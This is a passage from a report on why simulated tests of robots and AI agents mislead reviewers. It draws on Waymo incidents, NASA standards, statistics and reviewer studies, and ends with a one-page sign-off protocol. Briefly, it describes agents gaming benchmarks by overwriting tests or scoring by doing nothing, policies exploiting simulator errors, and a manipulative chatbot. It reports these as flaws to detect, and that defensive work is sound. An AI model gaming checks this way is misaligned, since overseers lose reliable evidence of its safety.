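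Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that a year later, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The count probably covers a longer period after the fix than before it, so it doesn't show that the fix made things worse. Opening a query also doesn't mean that NHTSA found the fix inadequate.

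At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in January 2026. A remote worker, prompted by the car to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A simulation of the software alone would miss this failure if it assumed that remote staff always answered correctly, just as simulated customers who always give the right order number hide problems with a returns agent.

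Waymo's cars also kept entering closed construction zones after a fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes several earlier incidents on freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and software updates that reached all its driverless cars by 29 June 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways in November after three cars entered another closure, though nobody was hurt. Again, the recall report does not mention simulation.

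For Waymo, the public record therefore shows what happened on the road, but not what reviewers saw before they released the fixes or what their tests left out. It also gives no evidence about appearance. NHTSA asked for the missing information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which told Waymo to describe every test and simulation related to the school-bus incidents, including the measures it used and the results. NHTSA asked Waymo the same question in a separate investigation of school zones, but the company's answer appears to be missing from the public copy. Companies may have good reasons to protect technical details, but without them outsiders can't tell whether a test was poor or whether someone ignored a warning from a good test.

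### Why people relied on the tests

Missing tests best explain why the results in the first three cases were misleading. Habitat did not make robots stop at walls, Boeing did not run the whole mission with real hardware, and SWE-bench Verified rejected some correct solutions. But missing tests don't explain why people trusted the results. People may not have noticed the gaps, or may have known about them and gone ahead for other reasons.

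An obvious reason to use automated tests is that they save time and labor. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours to run their policies on the real robot, with a person watching throughout, but less than a minute to run them in simulation. OpenAI's original review of SWE-bench had three experts check each of 1,699 tasks, about 5,100 reviews in all, and still missed flaws that a closer look at 138 tasks later found. In both cases, people would have used quick automated tests even if the results had looked dull.

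The evidence on schedule is weaker. On 30 October 2025, Waymo decided to release its school-bus fix outside its usual timetable, and it began installing the fix six days later. That left little time for testing, but the danger to children at bus stops was a good reason to hurry, and Waymo could have run many simulations in six days. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes a more gradual approach. Zoox found 62 unnecessary lane crossings in just over three months, released an update that addressed some of the causes, kept monitoring its vehicles, and released a second update six weeks later. The first fix was incomplete, but this is less worrying because Zoox knew it.

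Commercial pressure could have affected Boeing, Waymo and the companies that advertised their SWE-bench scores, but these records don't show how much. This kind of mistake doesn't require commercial pressure, since researchers accepted sliding robots in an academic contest with far less money at stake.

The environments' appearance could also have contributed. A lifelike room might have kept someone from asking what happens when the robot hits a wall, and a list of real software issues might have kept someone from reading the tests. But Habitat is the only one of these environments in which reviewers are known to have seen realistic images, and the people who used its scores were comparing research methods, not approving a robot for use around people. These cases are therefore a weak test of whether polish biases a safety sign-off.

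These cases are also a biased sample, because each was chosen for something that went wrong. To learn whether polished tests mislead people more often than plain ones, researchers would also need to count the polished tests that predicted reality well and the plain ones that did not. *PolaRiS*, which uses photorealistic copies of real scenes, would count as a polished test that predicted well.

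## What an environment must show before its results count

Habitat let robots slide along walls, and Boeing's emulator was flawed. Checking each simulator before trusting its results could have revealed both faults. Engineers call this process verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks whether a simulator works as its designers specified, and validation checks whether it matches reality closely enough for its intended use. Accreditation is an authorized person's decision to accept the simulator for that use.

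Suppose the warehouse company builds a conventional simulator in which a robot moving at 2 metres per second should stop in 34 cm. If the simulated robot stops in 34 cm, this part of the simulator passes verification. If the real robot takes 80 cm on the company's dusty floor, the simulator fails validation. The safety manager might still accept the simulator for estimating how many boxes the robots move per hour, but not for deciding how close they may come to people.

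### Enough fidelity for a stated use

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation relative to a simulator's intended uses, so a simulator can be valid for one decision and not for another. The standard also recommends modeling only the interactions that matter for the intended use, to reduce risk. On this view, extra realism has no value in itself. The simulator that teleported Truong and colleagues' robot dog was good enough for testing routes, but it couldn't have shown whether the dog would trip on a step.

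Oefinger and colleagues apply the same principle to world models. They argue that a world model's behavioural fidelity needs to be certified for the actions that the policy under test chooses.

### NASA's eleven factors

NASA developed its standard partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from 2024, and NASA (2026) is a handbook on complying with it. The standard has five factors for rating a simulator when developers finish it and six more for rating the results when someone uses it. Each factor gets a level from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4.

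| Factor | What it covers | What level 4 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | Origin of the data behind the simulator | All data traceable to the real system and accurate enough |
| Verification | Whether the simulator follows its specification | Reliable checks of the whole simulator, with all errors within the project's limits |
| Validation | Whether results match reality | A match with the real system, where it really operates, across its full range |
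| Development review | Who examined the simulator | Independent experts who also reproduce the evidence |
| Development management | Control of versions and procedures | Controlled procedures that developers measure and improve |
| Use assessment | Whether the simulator suits this use | A use within the validated range and nearly identical to earlier ones |
| Input pedigree | Origin of the inputs to these runs | All inputs traceable to the real system and accurate enough |
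| Uncertainty | How far the results could be off | Statistical analysis that includes every known source of uncertainty |
| Robustness | How results change when inputs change | Known effects for most variables and many combinations |
| Use review | Who examined the results | Independent experts who also reproduce the evidence |
| Use management | Control of how people run the simulator | Controlled procedures that users measure and improve |

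None of the eleven factors is about how realistic the simulator looks. For validation, level 1 requires only a sound design, level 2 requires some important results to match measurements from a similar system, and level 3 requires all important results to match the real system in a representative setting. If the company compared its simulator only with a similar robot in a laboratory, it could not score above level 2.

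For simulated and real results to match, the uncertainty ranges around their averages must at least overlap. This is a weak test when there are few real runs. If a robot succeeds in all five of its real runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 48% to 100%, so a simulated success rate of either 55% or 95% would match. Projects can set stricter criteria.

Some of the factors are hard to apply to world models. Verification can cover little more than the training code, because a world model contains no braking formula to check, so most of the evidence has to come from validation. Level 3 for data pedigree also requires developers to know the origin of all the data, which is difficult if the company starts from a general video generator.

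NASA wants a simulator to be as sensitive to changes in its inputs as the real system is, so a result that barely changes can be a sign of a flaw in the simulator. In *WorldFailBench*, the steady results were a fault because world models usually understated the effect of changes to a scene.

NASA lets each project set its own minimum levels, based on the consequences of a wrong decision and how much the decision depends on the simulator. That dependence is negligible if the project has ample test data from the real system in its real environment. The warehouse company can't stage thousands of near-collisions, so it depends heavily on its simulator and should demand strong evidence. NASA also advises against combining the factors into one score. A world model with level 4 for management and level 0 for validation would have a respectable average, even though nobody had shown that it matched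 reality.

Anyone who uses a simulator outside its validated conditions must label the results with a warning that explains which limit they exceeded, by how much, and with what consequences. If the company had validated its simulator only on dry floors, every rollout on a wet floor would need such a label.

ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models of medical devices, follows similar logic. Users state the question and the model's role in answering it, then judge the risk from how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence they need. NASA provides a common scale for that evidence, while V&V 40 lets users define their own levels.

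### Rules for driverless vehicles

Under EU law, an outside authority assesses whether a driverless vehicle's simulations are credible. Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to document how they manage their simulation tools, their staff's expertise, the tools' scope and assumptions, the origin of the data, and the results of verification, validation and uncertainty analysis. They must show how much fidelity the test needs, justify the gap they tolerate between simulated and real results, and add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty. For example, if simulated stopping distances could be 20 cm too short, a manufacturer might add 20 cm to the clearance it requires.

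The approval authority has to assess these documents, but it does not have to run physical tests. It is not allowed to overrule the manufacturer's judgment of its own staff's expertise. An authority that ran no tests would judge the simulator mainly by the manufacturer's account, much as a reviewer may depend on an agent's report of its own work. Manufacturers must show each year that their vehicles' safety on the road is consistent with the original assessment. This could expose simulations that were too favourable, but only after the vehicles were in use.

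The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking and left the simulation rules unchanged.

The UN adopted similar rules in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria" and must monitor their vehicles' performance after release. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month later. The rules consist of UN Regulation 185, as numbered by the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and a global technical regulation. The proposal for the global technical regulation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for simulation, track tests and real-world tests together.

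An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance already had an annex on the credibility of virtual tests. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the new rules in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. The new rules cover road vehicles, so the warehouse company would not have to follow them but could borrow their methods.

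### The admissibility ladder

All these methods compare a simulator with something independent of it, such as a physical law or a recording, but a world model may generate an event that nobody has recorded. Oefinger and colleagues therefore propose five levels for world models, and a model must meet each level before it can reach the next.

| Level | What people may conclude | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
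| L0, generation quality | Nothing about the policy | Coherent, stable video |
| L1, action-robust | The generated world responds to the policy | Different actions lead to correspondingly different rollouts |
| L2, envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within stated limits | A stated range of conditions and rollout length, checks against real behaviour, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs |
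| L3, failure-attributable | Failures at or beyond the limits are traceable to the policy or the world model | Known signs of failure in unfamiliar conditions and a method for separating the two causes |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the limits, success in the world model predicts real success | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

L0 supports no conclusion about the policy because a smooth video can depict an inconsistent world. A box might pass behind a shelf and come out slightly larger, even though no single frame looks wrong. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, draw the same distinction between a coherent sequence of images and a consistent world behind it.

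The pass mark for L1 is low. Oefinger and colleagues tested eight manoeuvres and passed any world model that followed commands significantly more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. With 400 clips, a score of about 16% would be enough, so a model could pass while getting most commands wrong. They acknowledge that L1 shows only that the world responds, not that it responds correctly.

L2 depends on detecting unfamiliar inputs. One method is to train several world models and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning. But if they were all trained on data from the same careful forklift drivers, they may all make the same mistake. Another method, conformal prediction, compares each new input with a set of familiar ones and flags it if it is unusual enough. In the simplest version, the company could set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags about 5% of familiar inputs,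 but that would not limit how many unfamiliar ones it missed.

Even L4 is too weak for a safety sign-off if it requires only a correlation, because a correlation can be high while the success rates are wrong. The company would also need evidence that the simulated failure rate was close to the real one.

Oefinger and colleagues have so far applied only L0, L1 and one part of L2 (how long rollouts stay accurate) to the driving models Vista and Epona. They derived the levels from first principles and older standards, and have not yet tested whether they are sufficient or in the right order. The order is questionable because researchers can measure the correlation for L4 without meeting L2 or L3. Oefinger and colleagues add that no L2 method yet works across different kinds of robot, and that L3 requires records of real failures, which are scarce.

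### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the robot completes 300 independent simulated crossings without a failure. If its failure rate in the simulator is p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. A robot that met workers 200 times a day and failed 1% of the time would fail about twice a day.

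The runs must also be independent and typical of the robot's work. If all 300 used the same ten shelf layouts, and the layout alone decided the outcome, the company would have only ten observations and a bound of 26%.

Even with 300 good runs, the bound applies only inside the simulator. Let r be the real failure rate and s the share of real failures that the simulator also shows as failures. The simulated failure rate is then at least s × r, so:

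r ≤ p/s

In the difficult crossing from earlier sections, only one in five of the failures that happen in real use also appears in the environment, so a 1% limit on the failure rate inside it becomes 5% outside it. If nobody knows this share, s, the 300 clean runs set no limit on the real failure rate, because s could be close to zero.

The company can estimate s from paired runs, in which the same policy starts from the same situation once in reality and once in the simulator. Suppose it has 20 pairs in which the real robot failed. The table uses 97.5% limits for both p and s, so that the final limit holds with at least 95% confidence.

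| Real failures that the simulator also showed | Lower limit on s | Upper limit on the real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 83% | 1.5% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% | 2.2% |
| 4 of 20 | 6% | 21% |
| No paired runs | None | None |

The same 300 clean runs can therefore support a limit of 1.5% or 21%, depending on the results from 20 pairs. The third row is plausible, since a released world model that Xu and colleagues tested scored 79% of failures as closer to success.

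Paired runs can also correct an average success rate, but simulation reduces the need for real testing only to the extent that its results match the real ones run by run. Suppose the simulator gives 94% over 2,000 runs. In 200 further pairs, the real robot succeeds 140 times and the simulated one 188 times, a difference of 24 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 70%. If every run that failed in simulation also failed in reality, the margin of error is about 6.0 points. The 200 real runs alone would give 6.4 points, so the 2,000 simulated runs barely narrowed the margin. If the simulator had also reproduced 56 of the 60 real failures, the margin would have been about 2.8 points.

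### Unfamiliar actions and exploited errors

The calculation assumes that s is the same in the paired runs as in the 300 clean ones. That assumption may be wrong if the company collected its pairs on dry floors and then simulated wet ones.

A new policy can cause the same problem in the same warehouse if it often does things that the world model's training footage rarely shows. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. Suppose the forklift drivers in the footage braked late in one approach in 1,000, and the world model predicts every approach correctly except those with late braking. It will be 99.9% accurate on similar footage. If the robot's policy brakes late in one approach in ten, accuracy will fall to 90%, and all the errors will be in the approaches most likely to end in a collision.

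Training can make this worse by steering a policy towards a simulator's errors. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them if a policy can exploit it. If the world model wrongly shows late braking ending in a safe stop, training in it will reward the robot for braking late to reach the shelf faster. The simulator will then hide a larger share of the robot's real failures. An estimate of s based on pairs from an earlier version of the policy would be too high, so the limit on the real failure rate would be too low.

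Testing many policies and keeping the best also weakens the result, even if none of them exploits anything. A policy that fails in 1% of simulated runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. With 20 such policies, the chance that at least one completes all 300 is 63%. The company should choose its policy first, then run 300 new tests and collect new pairs with it.

### Cost and the shortage of failures

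People inside NASA resisted its standard at first. When NASA asked its ten centres in 2008 whether they agreed with adopting it, five did not, according to a NASA presentation (2010). The current version has 43 requirements, most of them for keeping records. But projects can drop requirements with approval, and a team that has no estimate of its uncertainty can comply by saying so. Compliance can therefore take fairly little work, but it protects people only if the decision-maker takes such admissions seriously.

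The paperwork could also bias reviewers in the same way as polish. The 2010 presentation stresses that the levels rate how rigorously people worked, not credibility itself. NASA suggests showing them in bar charts or radar plots, and a busy reviewer could easily mistake a well-filled plot for a measure of accuracy. The standard was 11 years old when Starliner missed its orbit after tests with a flawed emulator, but contractors must follow it only where their contracts require it, so the flight is weak evidence about whether the standard works.

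Real runs are a more serious burden. Kadian and colleagues' robot took about six minutes per run, so 200 real runs would take 20 hours, which seems reasonable to ask of a company that wants robots to work among its staff. Failures are harder to collect. If a robot fails in 1% of runs, collecting 20 failures would take about 2,000 runs, or 200 hours. If it fails once in 100,000 runs, collecting 20 would take more than 20 years of continuous testing.

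The company could instead use failures from worse policies, stage collisions with a padded dummy, or spoil good runs on purpose, as Xu and colleagues did. These are much cheaper but may not resemble the rare failures of a good robot. The company could also save money by checking L0 and L1 first, which takes only computing time and existing tools, and then paying for real runs only for the world models that pass.

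If the company still has too few failures, it can approve the robot for more limited use. At 1 metre per second, the robot would stop on the dusty floor in about 23 cm instead of 80 cm. A barrier between the robot and the staff would work even if the world model were wrong. The robot would move fewer boxes, but the company could raise the speed limit as it collected more real runs.

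## Review procedures that limit the pull of impressions

Even after a world model has passed its checks, someone has to judge the rollouts, and a lifelike clip or a passing verdict supplied in advance can sway that person. To limit this, the warehouse company can change what its reviewers see and when they see it, and it can test the reviewers.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Cognitive forcing interrupts a decision so that people think before they accept an answer. The warehouse reviewer might have to watch a clip and record a pass or fail before the software shows the AI judge's verdict.

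In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of forcing in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but it picked out the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. One design made people decide first and let them revise after seeing the suggestion. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they asked.

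| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people did much better with forcing than with an immediate suggestion, but those with no AI did better still. Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67% by a rough estimate from the averages. A safety reviewer should usually accept that trade-off. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

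In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), Buçinca says that participants disliked the interventions, but the ratings in the original paper are milder. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system again were not significantly lower. Those who rated trust and preference higher tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose review software by user satisfaction could easily choose badly. The magazine article also suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate more friction than consumers do.

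Later tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the what-if group the most. That difference was significant, but no group differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful.

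A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants, appears to show that the assumptions prompt made people less accurate. It also reverses the paper's finding that people did worse on tasks with errors, so right and wrong answers may be coded backwards in this analysis.

Deciding first also doesn't guarantee that people resolve a disagreement. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 people to answer staff questions with help from a language model. Making people write their own answer first improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from text the model had invented. People often kept their own correct answer and added the AI's after it, even when the two conflicted. A review form with a free-text box would allow the same thing, so the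 warehouse form should make the reviewer choose one verdict and explain any change.

A simple warning may work as well as requiring people to reflect. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. Those who saw no warnings followed 71.7% of its slanted recommendations. Warnings during the conversation cut this to 53.7%, but a group that also had to write a reply to each warning did not differ detectably from the group with no warnings. Each group had 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from warnings that required a reply. The paper also cites an experiment on mental health emergencies in which forcing people to reflect failed to counter a biased AI.

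*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested leaving out part of the AI's explanation so that people had to work out the rest. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. People can check such answers quickly, which may be why full explanations helped there and not in the meal experiment.

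The main drawback of deciding before seeing the verdicts is that it takes longer, because the reviewer can't use them to skip clips. At two minutes each, 2,000 clips would take about 67 hours, while a random sample of 100 would take a little over three.

### Fixed criteria, plain views and event tables

A reviewer who watches the clips before deciding how close the robot can come to people may base that limit on how attractive a clip looks. The company can prevent this by writing its pass criteria first. For the crossing, it might require the robot to deliver its box, touch nobody and stay at least 50 cm from every worker in all 300 test runs. Software can then apply the rule to the recorded positions.

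Liu and Gao's study of AI security auditors shows the risk of choosing a method after seeing the results. The best of several instructions appeared to raise the auditors' accuracy by 18 percentage points, but the gain did not reappear on new code samples. A clearance limit could be just as unreliable if the company picks it because its robot happens to meet it. But fixed criteria can miss dangers that nobody expected, such as a robot that keeps its distance from workers but parks across a fire exit. The company should therefore let reviewers fail a run for any reason, but not let them pass one that breaks the rule.

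A plain view shows the same run without the lifelike graphics. In a conventional simulator, the company would save the positions of the robot, workers and shelves many times a second, then draw them from above as labelled outlines with a distance scale. It should replay the saved positions rather than run the policy again, because a policy that relies on camera images might behave differently with plain graphics. The overhead view would also remove the errors people make when judging distances along the camera's line of sight.

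The case for plain views is inferred from the naval studies of symbols and realistic icons, in which participants did not review agents. A grey drawing wouldn't remove the expectations that may have made viewers lenient about snooker, and it could omit something important, such as a wet patch on the floor. Showing the plain view first and the realistic clip afterwards would preserve that information, though reviewers would have more to watch.

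Plain views are harder to produce from a world model because another model would have to estimate from the video where everything was. If those estimates were bad, a tidy diagram would look more reliable than it was. Even conventional software agents often lack a public record that outsiders could use to make a plain view. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that make a random process repeatable) needed to reproduce a run.

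For the returns agent, the plain view could list its database changes without the chat. A reviewer would see that the agent refunded £60 for order 58211, which cost £40, before reading its courteous explanation.

An event table leaves out the pictures. CHEX worked well in one naval task but not in a busier one, where it listed trivial changes. The warehouse table should therefore list only events relevant to the pass criteria, such as contact, hard braking or a gap of less than a metre. The company could test the software that compiles the table by adding a near-collision to a log and checking that the table includes it.

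Reviewers should also not know whether the company calls its simulator photorealistic, since the label alone could raise their expectations, as the lifelike mannequin did for Massoth and colleagues' students. But somebody has to know how well the simulator matched reality, so one person has to check the environment and another has to judge the runs.

### Seeded faults and the record of approvals

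Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 robots, of which 10 are unsafe, and each approves 90.

| | Unsafe robots rejected | Safe robots rejected | Robots approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 9 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 90 | 3.57 |
| Reviewer B | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 90 | 0 |

Reviewer B does no better than chance at telling safe robots from unsafe ones, yet the company's register would show 90 approvals and 10 rejections for both reviewers. Accidents might eventually expose the difference, but only among the approved robots. The company would not learn how many of the rejected robots were safe.

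The company can get an answer sooner by seeding faults. It mixes runs with known failures into the ordinary ones, unlabeled, and counts how many the reviewers catch. The failures could come from an older policy that hit a shelf, or from runs where the company delayed the robot's brakes on purpose. The company also needs runs that it knows are good, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault. It can then use the rates of correct and mistaken rejections to calculate d′ and c.

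Suppose the reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded faults and also finds six failures among the ordinary runs. If ordinary failures are as easy to see as seeded ones, the reviewer catches 60% of them, so the ordinary runs probably contained about 10 failures, and four remain unfound. With only 20 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 36% to 81%, so the total could plausibly be from seven to 17, even before allowing for chance in the six found. Adding a second reviewer with the same catch rate would raise the share caught to 84% if the two reviewers missed faults for unrelated reasons, but they would probably miss some of the same ones.

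Researchers already plant errors to measure how well people check AI output. Ghosh and colleagues did so with writing plans, and Dissanayake and colleagues with code. These studies support planting errors to measure reviewers, but they don't show that it improves their reviewing. Some of Dissanayake's participants did say that seeing their results made them check more carefully.

Seeding can also make reviewers seem better at finding faults than they are. If they know that one clip in five contains a fault, they will probably look harder than they would for a fault in one clip per thousand. Catching an obvious crash shows only that they are paying attention, so the company should include subtle faults. It should also keep the number of seeds secret, and it must remove them before it calculates the robot's success rate.

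### Checklists in surgery and in AI testing

A checklist makes people less likely to forget a step and may prompt a conversation that would not otherwise happen. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi and London. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

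Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario encouraged all of its hospitals to use it. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and Saskin, 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted it and found no improvement. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. NEJM Journal Watch reports that each three-month period included over 100,000 procedures and that the death rate, 0.71% beforehand, did not change significantly either. In samples that large, chance would usually move the death rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the researchers would almost certainly have noticed if deaths had halved as they did in the first study.

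Staff may have ticked boxes without doing the checks. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, which draws on an editorial by Leape of Harvard, questions hospitals' own reports of how fully they used the checklist. But incomplete use can't be the whole explanation, because the eight original hospitals didn't complete every item either and still improved. People have debated whether the checklist itself or a change in culture produced those gains. Both studies compared results before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, so other changes could also have affected the results. Ontario's hospitals started with far fewer complications, which left less to improve, and three months may have been too short for habits to change.

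The warehouse company should therefore not expect a mandatory form to produce the same results that a committed team got with it. The form is more likely to help if it makes the reviewer and the engineer discuss a doubtful run.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist helps people examine an AI test before they trust an agent's score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the checklist, which is based on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws and the researchers' own experience. The first part covers task validity, which means that an agent can succeed only if it has the skill being tested. For example, the agent should have no access to the answers, and nothing from earlier tasks should remain in the environment. The second part covers outcome validity, which means that the scoring recognises success, and includes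 items on the quality of software tests and the accuracy of AI judges. The third part covers whether developers disclose flaws, statistical uncertainty and suitable comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting.

| Benchmark | Defect | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
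| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, software features | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not their arrangement | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena, website tasks | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
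| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

An agent that did nothing on τ-bench's airline tasks outscored one based on GPT-4o, which solved 35%. A robot that never moves would likewise pass the warehouse company's review if the only rule were "no collisions", so the criteria should also require the robot to deliver the box.

The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One of its checks looked for a SLEEP command in the database log without confirming that the command had run, and this flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. Another flaw gave agents a shortcut to a server that was meant to be off limits, and success rates fell by 10 points once the developers closed it.

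These results show that a careful audit finds serious defects, but they don't show how much the checklist helped. Zhu and colleagues are experts who drew on known flaws to write the checklist, and they did not compare their audits with those of similar experts who didn't have it. Each item also counts for one point, so a benchmark could score well overall and still have a fatal flaw, such as letting agents rewrite the tests.

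*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to its own benchmark and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. This disclosure helps readers, but developers who assess their own benchmarks may miss gaps they don't want to find.

A checklist can make a reviewer more lenient. In a pilot, Liu and Gao gave an AI model 30 pairs of programs, one with a security flaw and one without. The model judged both programs correctly in 11 pairs when it had notes from an analysis tool, but in only five or six when the notes were written as a checklist. After working through the checklist, it was more likely to call the code safe. The pilot tested only one model on a small sample, but people might also assume a review is complete once they have finished the list.

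### When paperwork becomes the polish

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe to fly. The Nimrod Review (2009), an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

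A safety case's length and formality can make it look thorough, which is itself a form of polish. Every procedure described here could likewise look more thorough than it is. Reviewers can make up a first judgment just to complete the form, and engineers can choose faults that they know reviewers will catch. Islam and colleagues similarly argue that mandatory approvals in AI research tools can offer "the appearance of oversight without its substance".

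Written records remain useful despite the failures in the Nimrod case, since the inquiry used them to work out where the reasoning had failed. The case suggests keeping the sign-off short and linking each statement to a result that could have turned out differently. For example, "Reviewers caught 12 of 20 seeded faults" is informative because the result could embarrass the company, whereas "Reviewers examined 100 runs" would be true even if they had paid no attention. The company could also pay someone outside the project to look for reasons to refuse approval.

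### A one-page sign-off protocol

In this protocol, "direct" evidence means that a study tried the procedure itself, usually on a different kind of task. "Inferred" means that the procedure follows from evidence about the problem it addresses.

| Step | Problem it addresses | For the warehouse robot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the exact use | Approval spreads to untested conditions | Shared aisles, dusty floors, 1 metre per second | Inferred |
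| 2. Compare the environment with reality | The environment hides failures | Repeat 20 real failures in the world model | Direct: exposed the sliding robots in Habitat |
| 3. Try to cheat the test | Faulty scoring | Confirm that a motionless robot fails | Direct: found defects in AI benchmarks |
| 4. Fix the pass criteria | Polish shifts the threshold | Box delivered, no contact, 50 cm clearance | Inferred |
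| 5. Sample runs at random | Someone picks flattering clips | Let a computer choose 100 of 2,000 runs | Inferred |
| 6. Show events and a plain view first | Missed changes and naive realism | List close approaches, then show the overhead view | Direct but mixed for event tables, inferred for plain views |
| 7. Decide before seeing the verdict or report | Automation bias and fluent text | Record a pass or fail for each run | Direct but mixed |
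| 8. Add seeded faults and known good runs | Approvals hide poor judgment | Mix in 20 of each | Direct as a measure, inferred as a remedy |
| 9. Check each claim against the logs | False assurances | Measure the clearances that the report states | Direct for AI auditors, inferred for people |
| 10. Set an end date | An old approval covers a changed system | Review again after a new policy, world model or floor | Inferred |

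The order of the steps saves work. In the difficult crossing, the company would stop at step 2 if the world model reproduced only four of 20 real failures. It would then have to improve the world model or test the robot another way.

Suppose a new world model reproduces all 20 failures in fresh trials, and the robot completes 300 new runs without a failure. By the previous section's calculation, the upper limit on its real failure rate is 1.5%. At that rate, a robot that meets workers 200 times a day could still fail up to three times a day, so the reviewer should approve it only for aisles where a barrier separates it from people.

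Steps 5 to 8 would give each reviewer 140 runs to judge, which is nearly five hours of work at two minutes per run. That is a small effort compared with the real trials in step 2. If the company can't do every step, it should prioritize steps 2 and 3 over the viewing procedures, because a careful reviewer can't compensate for a test that hides failures or rewards a robot for standing still.

### An experiment to measure the bias

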